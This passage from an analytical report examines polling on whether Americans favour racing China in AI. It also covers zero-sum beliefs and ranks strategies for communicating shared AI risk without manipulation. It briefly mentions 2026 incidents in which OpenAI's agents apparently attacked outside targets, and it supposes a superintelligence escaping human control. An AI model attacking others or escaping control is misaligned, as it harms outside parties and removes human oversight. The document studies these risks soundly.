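Support for caution is lower in the polls where falling behind is a clearer possibility. That fits the idea that race framing persuades some people, but a comparison between polls can't prove it. The pollsters surveyed different populations at different times and asked about different policies. "Slow down" is a stronger demand than "stricter rules," which many people may imagine as tests and paperwork.

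Events probably don't explain the pattern. Politico's poll came after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets and Amodei had called for a slowdown, both of which should have made people more willing to slow down than they were in April. A cheap survey experiment that mentioned a Chinese lead to only half of the sample could settle whether the mention changes people's answers.

Even the results most favourable to racing fall well short of showing public support for it. A third of Americans preferred rapid development after considering a Chinese lead. In Politico's polling, 40 per cent of 2024 Trump voters thought the country should keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits, while 44 per cent wanted a pause.

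### Who pays for the questions

Some of these polls come from organisations with an interest in the answer. America's New Majority Project published its results with the advice that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions." On the other side, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear that AI will take their work, commissioned a survey on AI and copyright. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that rules for AI and copyright protection were more popular than the view that America must lead China in technology.

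A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing what to ask about and in what order. It is therefore reassuring that two polls with opposing sponsors both found more support for restrictions than for speed. RAND paid for its own survey out of operating income and philanthropic gifts, and its strong conclusion comes more from how it summarised the answers than from the question it asked.

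### The wrong groups want to lead

If race framing appeals to people because they think in zero-sum terms, the people with the strongest zero-sum beliefs should care most about leading in AI. Chinoy and colleagues found that general zero-sum belief was somewhat stronger among Democrats than Republicans, and stronger among younger Americans than older ones. Pew Research Center found the reverse pattern for AI leadership. Leading was extremely or very important to 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party. The share rose steadily with age, from 26 per cent of adults under 30 to 56 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

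General zero-sum belief therefore can't explain why Republicans and older people are keener on leading in AI. It could still matter within each group. Suppose that 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans have strong zero-sum beliefs, and that in both parties people with those beliefs are ten percentage points more likely to value AI leadership.

| Party | Value leadership: weak zero-sum belief | Value leadership: strong zero-sum belief | Value leadership: whole party |
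|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Republicans | 50% | 60% | 54% |

The party totals in this example match Pew's, even though zero-sum belief makes everyone keener on leading in AI. Fewer Republicans hold strong zero-sum beliefs, which slightly lowers their party's support for leading, but something else raises it by much more. If strong zero-sum beliefs were equally common in both parties, the gap between them would widen from 20 points to 22.

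Researchers would have to measure zero-sum beliefs and views on AI leadership in the same people to find out whether the real public resembles this example. None of the polls discussed here reports doing this. The comparison between groups rules out a simple version of the psychological account, in which a general zero-sum outlook explains who supports the race, but it does not show how much that outlook contributes.

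### Beliefs about trade, China and AI

More specific beliefs fit the pattern better. In Mutz and Kim's sample, people who saw international trade as zero-sum tended to be older, better educated and Republican. People in each of these groups are also more likely to care about AI leadership. In Pew's survey, half of the people with a bachelor's degree called leading extremely or very important, compared with 39 per cent of those without one. This overlap is consistent with beliefs about a particular rivalry mattering more than a general outlook, but it is only a resemblance between two surveys conducted more than 12 years apart.

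Social dominance orientation matches the pattern of interest in AI leadership less well. It was also more common among Republicans in Mutz and Kim's sample, and Pew found that men cared more about leading than women did (50 per cent against 36). But social dominance orientation was highest among less educated men, whereas interest in AI leadership rises with education.

Attitudes to China could produce the same pattern without any zero-sum thinking. In May 2026 American Compass (2026) asked 1,000 people whether 25 years of free trade and close economic ties with China had been good or bad for the United States. About 78 per cent of Democrats said they had been very good or more good than bad, compared with 42 per cent of Republicans. The share was 82 per cent in Generation Z and 49 per cent among baby boomers. Someone who thinks economic ties with China have hurt America has a reason to fear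 a Chinese lead in AI, whatever they believe about other kinds of competition.

Distrust of China could also affect opinion. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. A person who expects China to cheat might reject a joint slowdown even if they believe both countries would gain if they both complied. The same poll found that only 23 per cent of Generation Z thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to safety than rapid development at home, compared with 43 per cent of all Americans.

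Views of AI itself offer another explanation, since few people want their country to lead in something they dislike. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans held that view in the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC. According to Fortune, people under 30 were more worried about the pace than people aged 60 or older. Yet similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, and Republicans who care about competing with China mostly want this too.

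RAND's survey also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, which helps separate interest in the technology from worry about the rival. Overall, the answers looked almost identical to those about American leadership, with 72 per cent again giving at least a 6. After allowing for age, sex and education, however, people who were more familiar with AI placed more importance on American leadership but were no more concerned about Chinese leadership. RAND suggests that many Americans value leadership because they want the benefits of a promising technology.

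That would be an absolute-outcome reason for wanting to lead. Someone who held a strict zero-sum belief or cared only about rank should give the same answer to both questions, since an American lead and a Chinese lead exclude each other. The different effects of familiarity suggest that at least some people were thinking about something besides who would be ahead. Another possible interpretation, different from RAND's, is that people who already care about technology and national strength make more effort to learn about AI.

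### Does thinking that America is behind make people want to race?

In Pew's survey, the groups more likely to think China is ahead tended to care less about leading. This is the opposite of what one might expect from Roberts and Davidai's findings on threat.

| Group | Say leading is extremely or very important | Think China is more advanced | Think the United States is more advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
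| Republicans | 54% | 30% | 17% |
| Democrats | 34% | 43% | 9% |
| Men | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 41% | 7% |

Democrats and women are more likely to think that America is behind and less likely to mind. Perhaps people who don't care about the race admit more easily that their side is losing, or perhaps Republicans give a Republican president credit for being ahead. As with zero-sum belief, the relationship between thinking America is behind and minding could differ within each group. But these figures don't support the idea that politicians can create demand for a race just by telling people that China is winning.

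The impression that China is ahead is not new either. In the 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked half of their participants to rate American AI research against that of other industrialised countries, and the other half to rate Chinese research. About 46 per cent rated American research above average or best in the world, compared with 53 per cent for Chinese research. At the time, the United States had more AI companies than China and presented more papers at a leading conference. The impression has outlasted several large changes in the technology, so it probably depends more on a general view of China than on news about particular models.

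### China and countries outside the contest

There is much less evidence on Chinese opinion. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious in the country, in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and only 7.5 per cent thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. These students are much more optimistic than the American public, 53 per cent of whom told Quinnipiac in 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. But elite students are probably more optimistic than other Chinese people, and people can be optimistic about AI without wanting China to beat America.

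Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed a broader group of 2,036 Chinese respondents, chosen to match the population in age, gender and education. Their support for regulating AI was among the highest of the seven countries. In the conjoint experiment, they leaned towards safety over innovation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Indians had a modest preference for safety, while Americans, Britons and Germans had the strongest. The researchers suggest that people in China and India put more weight on the growth that technology could bring. If they are right, Chinese respondents may have given innovation more weight than others did without thinking about a rival.

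People in the two leading countries also differed from the rest on who should make the rules. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation to national regulation. People in China preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment in which people's views followed their country's competitive position.

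A country that is ahead has more to lose by sharing control, so its citizens may oppose international rules to protect that lead. The result could also arise because Chinese respondents trust their own government more than foreign ones, or hesitate to say otherwise in a survey. People in countries with little AI industry also have a reason to want international rules, since they would otherwise have no say over systems that other countries build. The study included only two leading countries, so it cannot show whether a country's position in the race explains the result.

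The results for different uses of AI are harder to explain by a wish to be ahead. Across the seven countries together, people preferred international regulation most strongly for AI in warfare, where falling behind a rival would be most dangerous. If they only wanted their own country to win, that is where they would most want it to be free of international rules. Fear of other countries' weapons could explain the preference, because people might well accept limits on their own country's weapons in exchange for limits on everyone else's.

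## How to communicate AI risk to people who think about winning

Most Americans prefer caution about AI, but fewer do when caution might mean falling behind China. Advocates of caution therefore have to persuade some people who care about staying ahead. Those people care for different reasons, so no single message will work on all of them.

The table ranks five strategies by the strength of the evidence for them.

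| Rank | Strategy | What it addresses | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct false beliefs about who leads and what the rival wants | Zero-sum beliefs that come from feeling threatened | Experiments, including one on how Americans see China |
| 2 | Show that both sides can lose | Zero-sum belief in general | Experiments on other subjects and one weak result on AI |
| 3 | Spell out the trade-off between racing and cooperating | The assumption that a country can have both | Comparisons between polls |
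| 4 | Present safety as part of leading | Positional preference | Surveys about salaries and cars |
| 5 | Offer rank for restraint | The wish for status | Examples from diplomacy |

Even the evidence for the first strategy concerns people's beliefs about rivals, and doesn't show that they would then support different AI policies.

### Correct false beliefs about the lead and the rival

Roberts and Davidai found that reminding Americans of their country's advantages over China made them less inclined to see China's gains as American losses. A speaker could try giving a similar, truthful reminder about AI. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, yet in July only 12 per cent of Americans thought their country was ahead.

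The correction could backfire. In Pew's survey, the groups more likely to think China was ahead tended to care less about leading, so news of an American lead might make some people keener to protect it. Reassurance based on which company has the best model also wouldn't last long, because the American lead in research is only a few months.

Beliefs about what the rival wants may matter more. In the earlier example of two equally capable teams, a team with an enmity of 0.6 does better by being careful if its rival is careful, and by rushing if its rival rushes. If the rival is careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 0.63*p* + 0.466(1 − *p*) and rushing is worth 0.598*p* + 0.49(1 − *p*), so being careful is better when *p* is above about 0.43. A team that had put *p* at 20 per cent and then learned it was 60 per cent would have a good reason to slow down, even if it cared just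 as much about winning. With an enmity of 0.9, rushing is better whatever the rival does, so correcting the team's estimate would not give it a reason to slow down.

People probably assume too much hostility in others. They consistently overestimate how zero-sum others are, and Plous thought the superpowers misread each other in this way. China's aims in AI are harder to establish. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence," whereas Abiri describes Chinese leaders who treat AI as a contest for national survival. A speaker can honestly say that experts disagree about China's aims, but not that China has no plan to race to superintelligence.

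### What negotiators get wrong about each other

Negotiation researchers study a similar mistake called the fixed-pie assumption, the belief that the other side's interests are directly opposed to one's own. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating over inspections of AI laboratories and over tariffs, and each country values getting its way on each issue at the following made-up number of points.

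| | Inspections | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 30 |
| China | 30 | 70 |

If the United States and China each compromise halfway on inspections and tariffs, each country scores 50. If the United States gets its way on inspections and China gets its way on tariffs, each scores 70. But American negotiators who assume that China cares as much about inspections as they do will expect China to refuse this trade, and may never propose it.

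The psychologists Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie studied negotiations of this kind in the laboratory. Pairs of people, each with a private score sheet, bargained over several issues, and the researchers asked them what they thought the other person wanted. Most began by assuming their interests were opposed. Those who learned the other person's priorities early tended to score more.

Davidai and Tepper review later research on what weakens the assumption. Negotiators are less prone to it when they have to explain their beliefs and when more than two parties take part, probably because both conditions make them think harder. Talks among many countries might therefore suffer less from it than talks between only the United States and China, although people bargaining over points in a laboratory have much less at stake than governments do.

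These findings are more useful to diplomats than to campaigners, because a negotiator can learn the other side's priorities by asking about them, but a voter who hears about a summit on the news cannot.

### Show that both sides can lose

Someone with a strict zero-sum belief thinks every contest has a winner, so a disaster that ruins both the United States and China makes no sense to them. A speaker can explain that the total can shrink, as it would in a nuclear war. Or the speaker can describe a third possible winner, which the listener can accept while still believing that somebody always wins. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might end up at the top of the international order, in which case both countries would have lost to it.

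In principle the warning should also work on people with positional preferences. In the earlier example, someone with a degree of positionality of one half would accept up to a 24 per cent chance of catastrophe for a big lead over China. They will want to race if they think the chance is 10 per cent, but if a speaker convinces them that it is 30 per cent, they will settle for shared prosperity, even though they would still like to be ahead.

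Psychologists have weakened zero-sum beliefs in several experiments by getting people to think further ahead. According to Davidai and Tepper, people were less inclined to think that companies profit at society's expense after considering how profits help pay for cheaper and safer products. Other participants saw trade as less zero-sum after considering how the money a country spends on imports can return as investment. Even simple purchases looked less zero-sum after people thought about the different priorities of buyers and sellers.

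However, these experiments drew attention to gains that people had overlooked, while a warning about AI draws attention to losses. Davidai and Tepper report that threat strengthens zero-sum beliefs and that a focus on losses probably does too. A frightening description of runaway AI could therefore make some listeners more certain that Chinese progress is bad for America. The closest test with AI is Zhang and Dafoe's. Their warnings about accidents had at most a small effect on support for military investment, so the question remains open.

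Telling people that an agreement is good for everyone may not be enough to persuade them. Davidai and Tepper cite research in which members of majority groups thought policies to help minorities would harm their own group, even when the policies helped both groups. Americans in Mutz and Kim's experiment similarly doubted their own gains when a trading partner gained too.

A seesaw makes a zero-sum relationship easy to picture, and Davidai and Tepper note that other relationships are harder to visualise. A speaker might therefore help people understand AI risk by comparing it to a fire in a row of terraced houses, which can spread from one house to the rest.

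Davidai and Tepper also suggest, as an idea for future research, asking people to explain step by step how one group's outcomes affect another's. Most people would struggle to explain how a Chinese cancer drug would make Americans worse off, but could readily give a good explanation of how Chinese cyberweapons would. The exercise might therefore weaken mistaken zero-sum beliefs without dismissing justified fears.

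### Spell out the trade-off

In the 2018 experiment, support for investing in military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperating with China. Some people may want both because they have never considered how they conflict. A speaker could describe what the United States would lose by racing, such as time for testing, and by cooperating, such as part of its lead, and then ask people to choose.

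This treats the audience fairly, but it may not increase support for caution. That support was lower in the polls where falling behind was a clearer possibility.

A more informative question would include numbers for both risks. Suppose a slowdown would raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 20 to 30 per cent and cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent. The slowdown would then be worthwhile for anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as a Chinese lead. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a speaker who invents precise ones misleads people.

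Some forms of cooperation require little trade-off. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University objects that the race narrative makes cooperation look like giving up an advantage. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao proposes managing risks separately from the competition over capabilities, starting with small steps such as comparing methods for testing AI, rehearsing accidents and setting up a channel for incidents. A speaker who defends such a channel as a worthwhile sacrifice needlessly concedes that it gives up an advantage.

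Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but think a country can influence its opponent's choice through deterrence and cooperation. If they are right, there is little trade-off to explain. But their conclusion depends on how bad a rival's victory would be, since a team that considers it bad enough does better by rushing, even against a careful rival.

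### Present safety as part of leading

People who want to be ahead may support safety if it helps them stay ahead. A speaker could point out that a company with poor security may lose its best model to thieves, or that failed training runs and forced pauses have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This message appeals to politicians because listeners can accept it without caring less about winning.

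An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Western governments hold the West back by presenting AI as a threat, which slows adoption, while China's national plan presents it as a mission. The article relies partly on conversations with 25 professionals, some of whom work in hospitals and schools and are unsure which AI tools their institutions allow. Their uncertainty is also a reason to have clear safety rules, which might help them adopt AI faster.

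Role-playing exercises offer some support for the idea that a country can combine safety with leadership in AI. In the games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), China's victories often came when players had reduced the risks from AI as much as possible. But strong safety efforts often failed near the end, because countries that were behind started a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its dominance. A country's lead can therefore alarm its rivals even if it develops AI carefully.

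The main danger of this strategy is that it will strengthen the preference it appeals to. In the earlier example, someone whose degree of positionality is 0.3 values shared prosperity at 53 and a big American lead at 51. If hearing that "safety keeps America ahead" raises their degree of positionality to 0.4, those values fall to 44 and 48. The listener now supports safety but would rather have the lead than shared prosperity.

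Support won in this way is also fragile, because someone who favours testing only as a means of winning will oppose it when it threatens the lead. It is easy to reverse the argument too, by treating the lead as part of safety and therefore as a reason to go faster. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported.

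The surveys on positional preferences suggest that many people would like their side to be ahead, but they don't suggest that people would see being safer as being ahead. Swedes cared a lot about how their cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their cars' safety compared, so people may not take much pride in having the safest AI.

### Offer rank for restraint

Restraint can bring a country status only if others notice and admire it. A government might seek that recognition by being first to let inspectors into its laboratories, or by hosting the signing of an international agreement. Larson and Shevchenko would call this social creativity.

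Some governments already seem to want this kind of credit. In an article for China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao proposed judging success in AI by how widely countries share its benefits as well as by benchmark scores. Xiao pointed to the new World AI Cooperation Organization and to China's promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries. China would do well by that measure. But countries that are behind have the most to gain from a new measure of success, and the United States, which is ahead on benchmark scores, may not be interested.

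Only one country can be the first to set a standard, so a contest over standards could become another race. Davidai and Tepper cite experiments in which seeing status as zero-sum made people more willing to use dominance to get it, but no more willing to seek it in socially acceptable ways. Countries competing to be first may try to impose their own rules on everyone else. Offering membership in a club of responsible AI powers would be safer, because more than one country can join.

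This strategy ranks last because the examples show only that governments like to take credit for restraint. The governments might have announced the same policies for economic or diplomatic reasons, and no government in the examples slowed its own AI development to gain status.

### When the proposal comes from the rival

People sometimes reject a proposal because of who made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the 1980s, Lee Ross and his colleagues showed Americans a plan for nuclear disarmament. Those told it came from Ronald Reagan liked it much better than those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In a later experiment, Jewish Israelis thought less of an actual Israeli peace proposal when they believed Palestinians had written it.

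Some suspicion of a rival's proposals is reasonable. Suppose that one in five proposals from neutral experts has a hidden disadvantage for the United States, and that half of China's proposals do. Someone who knows nothing else about a proposal should put the chance of a hidden disadvantage at 50 per cent if China made it, compared with 20 per cent if neutral experts did. Who made the proposal should matter less once people understand its terms and inspectors can check that both sides comply.

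This is a problem for the idea of shared risk, because some of its most prominent advocates are in China. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, argues that if each side expects the other to take advantage of any restraint, both will speed up. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a race could become a race to the bottom on safety, and many Americans would probably be more willing to hear this warning from them. Speakers can sensibly cite sources their audience trusts, but they shouldn't hide China's support for a proposal.

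### Does warning about a race help to start one?

Some researchers think talk of a race is itself dangerous. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. They worried that these could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

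*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites their paper and describes one way the narrative could do harm. Developers who see AI as a fierce competition may treat ethical considerations as impediments and drop them.

These arguments describe what rhetoric could do but don't measure its effects. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric also reflected real changes, including competition for a limited number of researchers and China's announced ambitions. Changing the rhetoric will achieve less if it comes largely from the rivalry itself.

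Anyone who accepts their argument has a problem, because a warning about a race has to mention the race. *Against racing to AGI*, *Beyond the AI Race* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* all mention it in their titles. Davidai and Tepper suggest that zero-sum ideas spread easily because they need little explanation, so a reader who skims a warning may remember only that there is a race. One more mention probably does little harm now that the idea is familiar, but a speaker can often avoid the word, for instance by saying that an AI accident in either country could hurt both.

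Speakers can avoid the word without denying the rivalry between the US and China, and denying it would make them less credible. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Even the article in Beijing Review describes the rivalry as real, and Xiao writes that cooperation on risks doesn't require an end to competition. The case for candour is strong, especially with listeners who already distrust the Chinese government, though it rests more on common sense than on experiments.

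Overconfident reassurance can also look wrong later. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs argued that countries rushing to deploy unsafe AI would endanger themselves as much as their opponents, which is still a good example of a message about shared risk. But it also told readers they need not fear a robot uprising because the real threat would come from humans. After OpenAI's incidents in 2026, that division between human and machine threats looks too simple.

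### Official language in autumn 2026

American and Chinese leaders talked about shared risk several times in autumn 2026 while continuing to compete. Besides setting up the channel for AI incidents, they agreed at their September summit in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications, although CBS News reported no major breakthroughs. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and would cover the technology's benefits as well as its risks (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

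The White House said the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The new name could make people more cautious about the technology or more eager for their country to have it first.

Bessent insisted that the November pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition," which is close to Xiao's idea of managing risks separately. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the Shenzhen meeting, includes Xi's call for human control of AI but not the military pledge. The details of that pledge therefore come from the American side.

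Britain has proposed a broader agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

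Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to secure the compact during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, but other countries have not yet agreed to it. The announcement describes loss of control as a problem for every country and mentions no rival. American officials might also be less suspicious of a British proposal than of a Chinese one, though Chinese officials may not see a close American ally as neutral.

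None of this shows that language about shared risk produced the agreements. OpenAI's incidents over the summer gave both governments a practical reason to want a channel, and a channel requires them to give up little. In Shenzhen, Trump still opposed global regulation, so hearing about shared risk evidently hadn't persuaded him to accept every kind of cooperation.

### Informing without manipulating

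All these strategies involve choosing what to emphasise, which can turn into manipulation. Communicators shouldn't claim more shared risk, or less rivalry, than the evidence supports.

| Overstated claim | Claim closer to the evidence |
|---|---|
| Everyone loses an AI race. | A race could end in disaster for everyone, but nobody knows how likely that is. |
| China isn't racing. | Experts disagree about whether China is trying to build superintelligence first. |
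| America is far ahead. | America has much more computing power, but its research lead may be only a few months. |
| Cooperation costs nothing. | Sharing warnings costs little, but slowing down alone for years could cost America the lead. |

The accurate claims are longer and probably less persuasive in a short survey. But in a real debate, opponents will point out the exaggerations, and listeners who care about winning may then stop trusting the speaker.

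A message can also mislead without containing a false statement. A campaign could tell Americans about their advantage in computing power, leave out how short their research lead is, and make them feel safer than they should. A campaign can check for this by asking whether it would be comfortable telling its audience why it chose each fact. Admitting that it mentioned American strengths to calm people's fears would be embarrassing only if it had hidden the weaknesses.

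People who want to race have the same obligations. A politician who warns that a safety rule would let China take the lead should be able to say how much time the rule would cost and how long the American lead is. Someone who says that whoever wins the AI race wins overall should add that the winner may not be able to control the AI.
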